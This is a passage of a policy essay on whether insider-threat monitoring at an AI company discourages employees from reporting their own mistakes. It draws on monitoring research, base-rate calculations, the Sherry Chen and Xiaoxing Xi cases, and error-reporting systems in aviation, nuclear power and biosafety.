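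Ravid and colleagues also found that employees had better attitudes when monitoring was less invasive and employers were more open about it. Insider threat programs can only partly meet these conditions, because they keep secret what triggers an alert and may capture private messages, which Ravid and colleagues class among the most invasive targets of monitoring.

### More watching, more rule-breaking?

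Across 11 samples with 2,815 people, Siegel and colleagues found that monitored employees engaged in slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as wasting company resources, mistreating colleagues and browsing the internet during work. This is their most awkward result for supporters of monitoring, because employers introduce monitoring partly to stop this behavior.

A correlation of 0.09 is very small, accounting for less than 1 percent of the differences between people. The results also varied widely across studies, so monitoring may reduce bad behavior in some workplaces and increase it in others. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory. In most of the rest, employers could have introduced monitoring because their staff were already misbehaving, which would produce the same correlation even if monitoring had no effect.

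The studies' measure of misbehavior is also a problem, because it relied on what employees said about themselves or their co-workers. If monitoring makes people less willing to admit things, monitored employees would have admitted to less than they had done, and the true correlation would be larger than the one measured. CERT's 2016 survey avoided this problem by using one person's estimates for each organization.

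In two studies reported in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, for instance by cheating on a test, stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. They argue that people who know someone is watching them feel less responsible for their conduct, and so become more willing to act against their own moral standards. The effect was weaker among employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly.

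This mechanism could affect self-reports even when staff are not afraid. An engineer who thinks of security as the monitoring team's job may assume that the team has already seen her transfer and will contact her if it matters. But if the transfer matched no trigger, nobody will contact her. Thiel and colleagues did not study this, and admitting an accident is different from resisting the temptation to cheat. Still, a company could easily reduce the risk by telling staff that its monitoring misses things and that it needs to hear about mistakes even if they have probably shown up in the logs.

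Researchers who study insider threats directly have reached similar but tentative conclusions. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that intrusive monitoring and profiling are likely to cause stress, and may alienate employees, lower morale and reduce creativity. It also says that in some cases technical methods of detecting insider threats "may even be counterproductive". These findings are reasons for caution, but they don't show how many reports a company would lose.

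### How much monitoring would have to catch

Even without a measurement of how much monitoring reduces reporting, a company can work out how effective its monitoring would have to be to make up for the lost reports. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose employees make 100 mistakes a year that nobody else would notice, and they report 60 of them. After the company introduces monitoring, they report only 45. The company must then find 15 of the 55 unreported mistakes through monitoring, or about 27 percent, to learn of as many mistakes as it did before.

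More generally, let r0 be the share of mistakes that employees report without monitoring, and r1 the share they report with it. To come out ahead, monitoring must catch more than this share of the unreported mistakes:

(r0 − r1) / (1 − r1)

The same drop in reporting does more harm at a company where people are usually candid, because fewer unreported mistakes remain for monitoring to find:

| Share reported before | Share reported after | Share of unreported mistakes that monitoring must catch |
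|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 60% | 45% | 27% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% |

If supporters are right that monitoring encourages people to confess, r1 will be higher than r0 and the result will be negative. The company would then know about more mistakes than before even if its analysts caught none.

The formula assumes that without the new monitoring, the company would learn about mistakes only from self-reports. But it probably already has ordinary logs. If those logs would have exposed 10 percent of the 40 mistakes that employees did not report even without the new monitoring, the company would have known about 64 mistakes in all. To match that, the new monitoring and the old logs together would have to find 19 of the 55 mistakes that employees do not report under monitoring, or about 35 percent.

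The harm also depends on which reports are lost. The engineer's transfer is large and crosses a boundary that the company watches, so a good program has a fair chance of catching it. Software is much less likely to notice that a researcher mentioned a security weakness to a friend over dinner. If employees mostly stop reporting mistakes that leave no trace, better software will not replace the lost reports.

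Finally, the formula counts an alert as equal to a report, which it usually isn't. An alert may come sooner, but it lacks the engineer's explanation of what went wrong.

If the company considers an alert half as useful as a report, monitoring has to catch 30 of the 55 mistakes, or about 55 percent, to make up for the 15 lost reports. How useful an alert is depends on what the company does next. An alert is almost as good as a report if the company only deletes the stray checkpoint, but the engineer's explanation is much more useful if the company wants to find the same old setting on other machines before that setting misdirects another checkpoint.

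## Can a program tell a mistake from an attack?

An analyst alerted to the engineer's midnight transfer has to work out what she was trying to do. At least four explanations fit the log. She may have overlooked an old setting, taken a shortcut she knew was against the rules, or meant to steal the checkpoint. Or she may not have typed the command, if an outsider had her password or an AI agent was working under her account.

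To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs facts that are more likely under one than under another. The settings file is more useful than the late hour. An accident becomes more likely if nobody had changed the file for eight months, and theft becomes more likely if somebody edited it at 11:40 that night. It also matters whether the destination is a storage account the company used last year or a private one somebody opened last week.

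Even good evidence can mislead. A thief who had noticed the old setting could have used it without changing it, and an honest engineer could have edited the file that night to get her test to run. Intentions can also change. An engineer could send the files to the wrong place by accident, discover this in the morning and decide to keep the copy. Only her later actions would reveal that decision, because the record of the transfer would be the same either way.

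### What CERT's cases leave out

Before a company treats a fact as a warning sign, it needs to know how common that fact is among insiders who attack and among everyone else. In CERT's repository, Gardner and colleagues count 375 incidents in which the insider had lost a job, 245 in which the insider had resigned, 57 involving a disgruntled insider and 55 involving suspicious foreign travel. Every case in the repository ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so the data can't be used to estimate how many innocent employees resign, feel disgruntled or travel abroad.

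A resignation by itself is very weak evidence of theft. Suppose 300 of a company's 3,000 employees resign in a year. Even if the company had three thieves and all three were among those 300, 99 percent of the people leaving would be innocent. It might still make sense to check what departing staff copy in their last weeks, since the group is small and the timing is predictable.

The figures for attackers are uncertain too, because they cover only people who were caught and taken to court. If employers watch departing staff more closely than others, they will catch more thieves among them, and resignation will look like a stronger warning sign than it is.

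Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that insider threat research lacks dependable data, especially about the traits of people who "might (or might not) commit an attack". They prefer court cases to surveys or artificial data because the facts of a court case are known and agreed. This makes court cases useful for learning how thefts unfold and which controls might have stopped them, but less useful to an analyst deciding whether a particular engineer is a thief.

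A company can find some of the missing figures itself. Before it switches on a new trigger, it could run the rule over the previous year's logs, with the names removed, and count the employees who match. If 400 of 3,000 match, the rule is mostly picking up ordinary work. A few of the 400 might be thieves, but thieves are too rare to affect the count much.

### Three thieves among 3,000 employees

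The base rate is how common something is in a population. When it is very low, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. The figures here are invented to show how this works.

Suppose 3 of the company's 3,000 employees are malicious, and its detector flags 90 percent of malicious employees and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 2.7 of the 3 malicious employees and about 30 of the 2,997 others, so only about 8 percent of the people flagged are malicious. An analyst would be badly wrong to conclude from the detector's 90 percent detection rate that the engineer is 90 percent likely to be a thief.

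In general, if a company has n employees of whom m are malicious, and the detector flags a share d of the malicious and a share f of the rest, the share of flagged people who are malicious is:

d × m / (d × m + f × (n − m))

Changing the assumptions shows which improvements matter most:

| Change | Malicious people flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
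| None | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Detector flags every malicious employee | 3.0 | 30 | 9% |
| Detector flags 0.1% of others instead of 1% | 2.7 | 3 | 47% |
| Analysts add a check of the context | 2.2 | 3 | 42% |
| Only one employee is malicious | 0.9 | 30 | 3% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten changes the result far more than catching every thief does. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argues that the rate of false alarms also limits how well software can detect break-ins to computer systems.

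The row for added context assumes that analysts look into each alert and keep 80 percent of the malicious employees under suspicion but only 10 percent of the others. This is a big improvement, but the company now misses 28 percent of its thieves instead of 10 percent, because some of them have convincing explanations. The calculation also assumes that the context is new information. If the engineer triggered the alert by sending files at night, door records showing she was in the building at night add nothing, although they can easily feel like confirmation.

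*Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013) reproduces an account of how the FBI tried to predict which insiders would turn malicious and ended up with a system "statistically worse than random". Newer software may well do better, but the rarity of thieves still makes prediction difficult.

How often the detector runs also matters. If it flags a random 1 percent of innocent employees each month, it will flag about 11 percent of them at least once in a year. In practice it would repeatedly flag people who work at night and move large files, and at an AI company many of them would be engineers who handle model weights.

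A false alarm about theft may still reveal a real mistake. A company that counted only thieves would undervalue such an alert, but counting every misplaced file as a success could obscure how rarely the company's suspicions were correct.

### Tests of blame

Safety practitioners have their own ways of sorting unsafe acts. David Marx, an aircraft engineer, would console people who make honest errors, coach those with risky habits and punish the reckless. Deliberate harm is a fourth category and usually calls for a criminal investigation.

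The engineer made an honest error if she did not know about the old setting. She had a risky habit if her whole team had stopped checking destinations because it took ten minutes and nothing had ever gone wrong. She was reckless if she read and understood a warning that the files were leaving the approved boundary but carried on. She intended harm if she wanted the files outside that boundary.

James Reason proposed several questions for telling such cases apart. Did the person intend both the act and its bad result? Had they been drinking or taking drugs? Did they knowingly break a rule that was clear and workable? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in the same circumstances? Did they have a history of unsafe acts? The question about colleagues is known as the substitution test. A manager can apply it by asking the person's peers whether they are sure they would not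 have made the same mistake. If they are not sure, blaming the person makes little sense.

These questions work well when people tell the truth about what they were trying to do. A thief will lie about intent, and the remaining questions were meant for people who did not want the bad result. Some of them can even help a thief, who can stay sober, choose a route where the rules are unclear, and keep a spotless record until the day they copy the data.

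The substitution test is particularly easy to exploit because it measures how understandable an act is, and a clever thief will choose an understandable one. If the old setting is on ten machines and has already misdirected files twice, every colleague will honestly say that they could have done the same thing, and the thief will pass. An honest engineer who made a strange mistake that nobody else can imagine making would fail. The test is still a good way to judge whether someone was careless, but it does not reliably show whether they were stealing.

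The question about past conduct favors people who hide their mistakes, because an engineer who reported three will have a worse record than a colleague who hid five.

Asking these questions can still turn up evidence about theft. Somebody has to check colleagues' machines to find out whether they could have made the same mistake. If ten of them have the old setting, an accident becomes more plausible. If only the engineer's machine has it, and nobody can explain how it got there, the security team has a reason to look further.

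### When a thief reports a mistake

A prompt report is evidence of innocence if honest people are more likely than thieves to make one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely they are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 92 of 100 stray transfers were accidents and 8 were thefts, and that 60 percent of the honest employees report the transfer by the next morning but only 5 percent of the thieves do. The company will receive about 55 honest reports and 0.4 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the people who report will be thieves. About 17 percent of those who stay silent will be thieves. Silence is therefore suspicious, but most silent people are still innocent and said nothing because they were embarrassed or had not noticed the transfer.

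If staff learn that the company always believes people who come forward, more thieves may report their thefts as mistakes. If 30 percent of them do, about 4 percent of the reports will be false. If thieves become as likely to report as honest staff, a report will not help the company tell a mistake from a theft.

Owning up is risky for a thief, though. It draws attention to a transfer that might have gone unnoticed and leads the company to the destination, where the access records may show who downloaded the files. It makes most sense if the thief already expects to be caught or the buyer has finished downloading. A report made before any alert is therefore better evidence of an honest mistake than one made after security has started asking questions. A late report can still be honest, since a person may discover a mistake only when somebody asks about it.

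The person's willingness to have their story checked also matters. The engineer can point to the settings file, let the company examine her laptop and give it the address of the destination. A thief could prepare for these checks but would have more to get right. The company should look at the access records in any case, because it needs to know whether an outsider has the weights. It can therefore test her story without first deciding that she is a suspect.

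Judging by her manner would be much less reliable. In HSToday's *Four Reasons Why It Will Be Harder to Catch the Next Insider*, the psychologist Judy Philipson, a former adviser to the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, writes that people are less likely to scrutinize or report someone they like, and more likely to misinterpret the actions of someone they dislike. An interviewer might therefore go easier on a charming thief than on an awkward engineer who is telling the truth.

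### Sherry Chen and Xiaoxing Xi

Context does not always clear an innocent person. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service in Ohio, developed a computer model to forecast the flow of the Ohio River. The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2018 ruling on her dismissal, *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce*, describes how she came under suspicion.

In 2012 Chen visited her family in Beijing. At a nephew's request, she met with a former classmate about a relative's contract dispute. The classmate was by then China's vice minister for water resources. The meeting lasted 15 to 20 minutes. Toward the end, he asked how American governments shared the cost of repairing dams and how much water the country had in total. She was embarrassed that she didn't know the total and offered to look it up.

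Back in Ohio she looked at a government website about dams and thought a password-protected part of it might help with her river model. A colleague gave her the office's shared username and password, which he kept in a binder so that anyone could use them if a dam broke. He sat with her for 11 minutes while they downloaded a file on Ohio dams. A few days later she spent 16 minutes alone in the database and downloaded the same file. She sent her classmate only public information and told him the database was for government users.

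Chen telephoned an official at the Army Corps of Engineers with questions about dams. The official then emailed a security officer that a foreign interest might be collecting the Corps' manuals, and described Chen as "a US citizen, but a Chinese national". The official later testified that she had meant a naturalized citizen.

A hub that combined records would have found that Chen traveled to China, met a senior foreign official and, within days, downloaded data from a restricted database using someone else's password. Together, these facts look like the pattern that insider threat programs exist to find, and an automated detector might well have ranked her near the top of its list. They leave out that sharing passwords was normal in her office, which CBS News' *U.S. fight against Chinese espionage ensnares innocent Americans* also reported.

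Investigators interviewed the colleague, who explained why Chen would need the database for her work and said he had shared the password. They decided the interview was not material and left it out of the file, so the officials who fired her never saw it. The judge called this "puzzling and unfortunate". The colleague got a letter of reprimand for emailing the password. Chen was arrested at her office in October 2014 and charged with unauthorized access and lying to federal agents.

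Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, but the Weather Service fired her a year later. In 2018 the judge reduced the dismissal to a 15-day suspension but did not clear her of everything. Some of the workplace charges concerned model data she had sent to a former colleague and were unrelated to China. The department appealed and put her on indefinite leave.

The government settled with Chen in 2022. She received $550,000 and an annuity valued at $1.25 million over ten years, according to the ACLU's *In Historic Settlement, U.S. Government to Pay Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist*. The ACLU, which helped represent her, blames discrimination. It also reports that the Commerce Department disbanded the security unit that first investigated her, after a Senate report described the unit as a "rogue, unaccountable police force".

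Investigators misunderstood the technology in the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. Prosecutors accused Xi in 2015 of emailing Chinese contacts information about a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films. Justia's *Xi v. Haugen* (2023), a summary of a later court ruling, describes how FBI agents came to Xi's home and held his family at gunpoint. The emails did not concern the pocket heater, and the government dropped the case within months.

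Xi says experts told the FBI agent about the error before the indictment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The government denies that the agent fabricated evidence, Courthouse News reported in *Appeals court weighs case over China-born physicist's wrongful espionage charges*. The university put Xi on leave, and Philipson writes that the case left Xi with no savings, enormous legal fees and a damaged reputation. In 2023 an appeals court allowed Xi's family to seek damages from the government, but not from the agent personally. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen* lists filings in the lawsuit as late as May 2026, eleven years after the arrest.

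Neither case began with an automated alert, and neither scientist was reporting a mistake. Two cases also cannot show how often such errors happen. But CERT's repository leaves out cases like these because they did not end in convictions. A researcher who studied only the repository would learn that foreign travel and unusual downloads precede espionage, but would never come across Chen, whose travel and downloads were not followed by espionage.

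### An alert as the start of an inquiry

Security professionals can reply that nobody should expect an alert to settle guilt. In the calculation above, the detector flags 33 of 3,000 people, and a flagged person is about 80 times as likely to be malicious as an employee picked at random. A small team could investigate 33 cases. Doctors use screening tests in the same way, following up a positive result with a better test before they treat anyone.

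This is a good answer to the base-rate problem. On this view, the Chen and Xi cases were failures of investigation, because investigators had or could have obtained the facts that would have cleared both scientists. Better rules about evidence would have helped more than a better detector or less monitoring.

But the reply depends on the inquiry doing little harm to innocent people, and a medical follow-up is a poor comparison if the patient loses her job while she waits for the result. An engineer deciding whether to report a stray checkpoint will not be reassured that an alert is only a starting point if she has seen a colleague lose access to the weights for three months because of one.

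Telling a mistake from an attack also depends on investigators keeping an open mind. Philipson, who reviewed the court documents, thinks the people who pursued Chen probably gave too much weight to negative events and too little to the credibility of their sources, and did not consider more plausible explanations. CERT advises investigators to look for evidence on both sides. Because the base rate of attacks is low, they have reason to go further, by assuming that the flagged person is probably innocent and looking first for the fact that would show it.

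An analyst reviewing the engineer's case could start by checking the date on the settings file, the owner of the destination account and the access records. These checks take an hour or two, and none requires telling her manager. The analyst could then ask her what happened and record her answer in the case file, whether or not it supported the alert. If the access records showed that an unknown person had downloaded the checkpoint, the company would need a full investigation even if she seemed honest. If they showed no downloads and the setting was eight months old, the analyst could close the case.

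## Can security and error reporting be kept apart?

Even an open-minded analyst works for the security office, and the engineer may not want to risk getting a less open-minded one. A company could instead try to have one team receive reports of mistakes and another look for thieves, with rules limiting what information they share. The US government has tried something similar for whistleblowers since 2011. Nuclear plants, airlines and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have longer experience with employees reporting their own mistakes.

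### A promise to leave whistleblowers alone

The 2011 executive order behind the federal programs, reprinted by the National Insider Threat Task Force, bars those programs from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. An employee whose agency violated the ban would have to rely on the whistleblower laws themselves.

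The 2012 minimum standards leave most of the details to agencies. The senior official in charge must consult the agency's lawyers and civil liberties officials so that the program respects whistleblower protections, and officials chosen by the agency head must review whether it does. In its 2024 guide, the National Insider Threat Task Force suggests that agencies also involve whistleblower protection officials in designing the program and consult them during inquiries.

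The guide also says staff should learn the difference between whistleblowing and leaking, which depends on who receives the information. An employee who sends a classified document containing evidence of fraud to an inspector general is a whistleblower, but one who sends it to a newspaper is a leaker. Monitoring software captures both messages, so an analyst can't tell that the program should have left a message alone without looking at it, or at least at the recipient's address.

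FBI training slides (2014) list "spills", meaning careless mishandling of information, as a category of insider threat alongside leaks to the media. The federal rules offer whistleblowers a promise of protection, however weak, but nothing comparable for people who admit their own mistakes.

### Senator Grassley and the FBI

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa and a longtime sponsor of whistleblower laws, had already seen monitoring capture protected messages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had monitored the emails of nine employees who were writing to federal watchdogs. Grassley and Representative Darrell Issa told the White House budget office that the monitoring "was not lawful", according to *FDA Asked To Explain Email Monitoring Policies* (Gaffney, 2012). The monitoring had also collected passwords to personal email accounts, as well as messages between employees and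 their lawyers, Grassley said in *Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate speech (Grassley, 2014).

In December 2013 Grassley asked the FBI for its insider threat training materials, including two videos called *Betrayed* and *Game of Pawns*. He wanted to check whether the materials distinguished whistleblowers from spies. The FBI sent the videos two weeks later and afterward offered a briefing, which took place on April 4, 2014, and lasted about ten minutes.

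Grassley told the Senate that the head of the FBI's program had said whistleblowers must "register" to be protected, and that the FBI officials had then walked out. An FBI spokesman denied any plan to register whistleblowers and blamed a misunderstanding, according to a 2014 Washington Post article, *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*.

Records released by the FBI (2014) include its own log of the meeting. The official who wrote it complained that the Senate staff had asked for a briefing on insider threats alone and then "badgered" the visitors about whistleblowing. According to the log, an FBI unit chief told the staff that, as far as he knew, the bureau suspends any insider threat investigation of a whistleblower. The log does not mention registration.

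That assurance has much the same problem as registration. The FBI can suspend an investigation of a whistleblower only if it knows who the whistleblower is, so an employee who had complained anonymously would have to identify herself to benefit from the policy. Grassley argued that confidentiality is sometimes a whistleblower's best protection.

Reports of mistakes raise the same difficulty. If the storage team keeps the engineer's report to itself, an analyst investigating her transfer will not know that she came forward. If the team tells the analyst, her report is no longer confidential. She might well prefer that the analyst be told, since her name is already in the log and her report is the best evidence in her favor, but a whistleblower whose name nobody knows has more to lose from disclosure.

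### The CIA and the whistleblowers' emails

Two weeks before the FBI meeting, the CIA had told Charles McCullough, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, about a case much like the one Grassley feared. Routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers had picked up emails between congressional staff and Dan Meyer, the official in McCullough's office who handled whistleblowers. Most of the emails concerned complaints that were pending or still being developed. CIA security staff compiled a report with excerpts, according to a memo by McCullough quoted in an opinion article in The Hill. The CIA's leaders were briefed on the emails, according to the article.

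McCullough told the congressional intelligence committees that the monitoring was "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence purposes. According to an opinion article in Just Security, he also worried that it might discourage whistleblowers. The public learned of his warnings only in November 2018, when his successor released them at Grassley's request (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications*, 2018).

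McCullough was making a prediction, and he did not report that complaints had fallen. Few employees could have known about the emails while his warnings were secret. But the case exposes a weakness in the 2011 order, which forbids programs to *seek* protected disclosures, because security staff can read such disclosures without seeking them. By McCullough's account, nobody at the CIA was looking for whistleblowers, and security staff read the emails because routine monitoring had collected them.

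An AI company that promised never to search for error reports could keep that promise and still read the engineer's message to the storage team. Rules on what security staff may do with such a message once they have it would protect her better. Grassley proposed such rules for whistleblowers. Agencies could separate protected messages from the rest, limit who sees them, and never pass a complaint back to the official accused in it.

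### The safeguards since 2014

In June 2014, Senators Wyden and Grassley (2014) wrote to James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, about plans to monitor people with security clearances continuously. The senators accepted that some clearance holders might need closer monitoring but wanted to know its limits. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, Clapper replied that the new programs would not intentionally target whistleblowers and that some safeguards were still being developed. The senators answered that agencies also needed procedures for messages they collected by accident.

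Congress did more about retaliation than about monitoring. A July 2014 law prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies. Grassley (2015) told a Senate hearing that FBI employees still had weaker protection than those at any other agency because they could not appeal to anyone outside the Justice Department. Congress strengthened their rights in December 2016, as the Whistleblowers Blog reported, and in December 2022 it let them appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which heard Sherry Chen's case. These laws help people after an agency has punished them, but do not stop an analyst from reading a complaint.

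Whistleblowers' position in 2026 is less secure in some respects. An inspector general found that the National Security Agency's nondisclosure agreements lack provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The Trump administration is considering a standard nondisclosure agreement for the whole government. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi expressed "serious concern" about its effect on people who report wrongdoing (Wagner, 2026, *NDA proposal for feds draws scrutiny on Capitol Hill*).

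The people who receive complaints also have less job security. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and that in 2025 his administration held up funding for the council that coordinates their work. Federal employees were supposed to be able to take a complaint to someone their agency did not control. This option is less useful if the recipient can be fired for taking the complaint seriously, and anyone an AI company appointed to receive reports would face the same risk.

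### Watching and reporting in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants watch their workers closely and depend on them to report problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant operators to check the background and psychological fitness of anyone who may enter sensitive areas unescorted. These workers take random drug and alcohol tests and must report their own arrests. They also learn to notice and report conduct by colleagues that might threaten safety or security, which is called behavioral observation. Each plant combines these measures with physical and computer security in an insider mitigation program.

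NRC rules also prohibit operators from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern. In a 1996 policy statement, which is not binding, the commission said it expects a "safety-conscious work environment", in which people raise concerns without fear of retaliation. A separate rule requires plants to identify and correct problems promptly, and workers at a typical plant file thousands of problem reports a year, including reports of their own mistakes.

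At nuclear plants, error reports and security reports usually go to different people. A report about a valve left in the wrong position goes to the staff who fix equipment and procedures, while a concern about a colleague's behavior goes to the people who decide who may enter the plant. Workers who distrust both groups can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations its own inspectors at every operating plant.

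The volume of problem reports is some evidence, though limited, that people can be candid about faults while their employer watches them for signs of sabotage. Every US plant has behavioral observation, so nobody can compare reporting with and without it. Filing reports is also a routine duty that inspectors check, and many of the reports concern worn equipment, which staff can report without embarrassment.

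The best-known failures had more to do with managers than with security. In 1996 the NRC ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to hire an independent group to oversee its handling of employees' concerns, after workers suffered retaliation for raising them. In 2016 the NRC told the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

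Managers can also use a security measure to retaliate. In 1996 the US Secretary of Labor ruled that Florida Power & Light had retaliated against an engineer for raising concerns when it ordered him to undergo a psychological fitness examination. Such examinations are meant to find unstable or dangerous workers. Keeping the reporting systems apart did not prevent this misuse, and the engineer needed someone outside the company who could overrule it.

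Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company has no resident federal inspectors. Its error reports may also be harder to separate from its security work, because a model checkpoint stored in the wrong place looks more like espionage than a valve left in the wrong position.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

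The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA has expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, has since received more than two million reports. It handles a typical report as follows:

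1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, check whether the report describes an accident or a crime and whether anyone needs an urgent warning.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
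5. Staff remove anything else that could identify the reporter, destroy the original and add selected accounts to a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, but the system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA passes on reports of those with the reporter's name attached, sending accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department.

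The protection covers only the report. If radar shows that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude, the FAA can still use the radar data to investigate and record a violation. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip and, if the mistake meets the conditions for leniency, avoid a fine or suspension. A thief who lied to NASA would gain little, because the authorities could still build a case from other evidence.

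This division would suit a company guarding model weights. Its security team could use the logs to investigate the midnight transfer, but could not use the engineer's own report to discipline her. The company would have to accept that some careless people would escape punishment because the best evidence against them was their own report.

The rest of NASA's method would suit the company less well. The FAA can learn from a near miss without knowing who was flying, but the engineer's company needs details that would identify her. The company could still use an anonymous account to warn other teams about the old setting.

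Many US airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, which are closer to a company's situation because the airline itself receives the reports. Staff generally have about a day to report, and the programs do not accept reports involving crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Usually one representative each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA review a report together and try to agree on what to do. This gives the employee's peers a say, as Dekker recommends, and keeps her manager from deciding alone. But an AI company would have to find substitutes for the union and the regulator.

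### Denmark's law of 2001

Danish air traffic controllers used to report few of their mistakes. In 2000 the head of their association explained on national television that they feared punishment, and parliament passed a law the following year to protect people who report. Controllers who report an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined based on what they reported. The protection does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage, or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. The law also makes it an offense to break the confidentiality of a report or to fail to report an incident.

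According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, the company that runs Danish air traffic control received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

That comparison exaggerates the change in candor, because the new system also collected many minor events. Reports of two aircraft coming too close together are a better measure, and they rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Controllers were probably not making three times as many serious errors, so most of the rise must have come from errors they would not have reported before.

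The law changed several things at once, so the figures do not separate the effect of immunity from the effects of confidentiality, the new duty to report, or the publicity. They also come from only one country, with no comparison group. Still, controllers became much more willing to report while radar and voice recorders continued to record their work as before, which suggests that they had worried less about the recordings than about what the authorities might do to them.

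An AI company could not copy this result by announcing a similar policy. The Danish controllers had a promise from parliament, which their employer could not withdraw after an expensive mistake. Also, few of their errors could have been taken for an attack.

### Missing plague and a contaminated virus

Work with dangerous pathogens is closer to the problem of model weights, because a missing sample could mean an accident or a theft. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Officials then debated whether everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens should have to join a formal personnel reliability program, with psychological screening and continuous observation similar to that for people who handle nuclear weapons.

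In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, opposed a new national personnel reliability program. It found little evidence that such programs could identify the rare scientist who would misuse a pathogen, and it worried that the burden would drive good people out of the field. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage scientists to take responsibility for safety and security. Supporters of stricter rules could point to Ivins, who had kept his access despite serious psychiatric problems.

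The government chose a middle course in 2012. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, must assess people's suitability before granting access and continue to assess them afterward. They must also have procedures for staff to report conditions in themselves or colleagues that could make the work unsafe. This duty to report concerns about reliability is different from the duty to report an accident, but a scientist who has just spilled a culture may not see the difference if the same office receives both reports.

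A report of a missing pathogen can turn into a criminal case, as it did for Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said the agents had misled him. Prosecutors brought 69 charges. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts, most of them about his financial dealings with the university and three about a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He received a two-year prison sentence.

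The FBI could hardly have ignored missing plague vials, and an AI company could not ignore missing weights. But even when an investigation is unavoidable, it matters to limit how its findings can be used. Butler's report led investigators to examine his contracts, and most of the convictions came from those. A colleague with untidy accounts might have concluded that it was safer not to count the vials. A rule against using such discoveries would have removed that fear, but it would also have let some real fraud go unpunished.

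In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly strain of bird flu and sent it to an agriculture laboratory, where chickens died. The CDC laboratory learned of the mistake in May, but the agency's leaders did not hear of it until July. Staff apparently thought they did not need to report it because the virus had stayed inside secure laboratories, so fear was not the obvious cause of the delay. Federal rules require laboratories to report a theft, loss or release immediately and file a form within seven days, but staff who are unsure whether the rules apply may still not report.

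### Which parts of the separation matter

The arrangements differ in more than their secrecy:

| Setting | Who receives the report | Limit on its use | What the limit excludes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal whistleblowing | Inspectors general, Congress | Programs may not target protected disclosures | Unlawful leaks | None in the 2011 order |
| US nuclear plants | The operator or the NRC | No retaliation for raising a concern | Deliberate violations by the employee | Prompt correction of problems |
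| NASA's system | NASA | The FAA may not use it in enforcement | Accidents and crimes | 10 days to qualify for leniency |
| Danish air traffic control | Aviation authorities | No penalty based on the report | Accidents, sabotage, drug or alcohol use | 72 hours |
| Pathogen laboratories | Federal regulators | No comparable limit | — | Immediate notice, then a form within 7 days |

An independent recipient mattered a great deal in the United States, where pilots who distrusted the FAA were willing to send reports to NASA. Denmark managed without one because its law stopped the authorities from punishing people over their reports. A company with a less independent recipient may therefore be able to compensate with a firmer promise about how it will use reports, provided employees can hold it to that promise.

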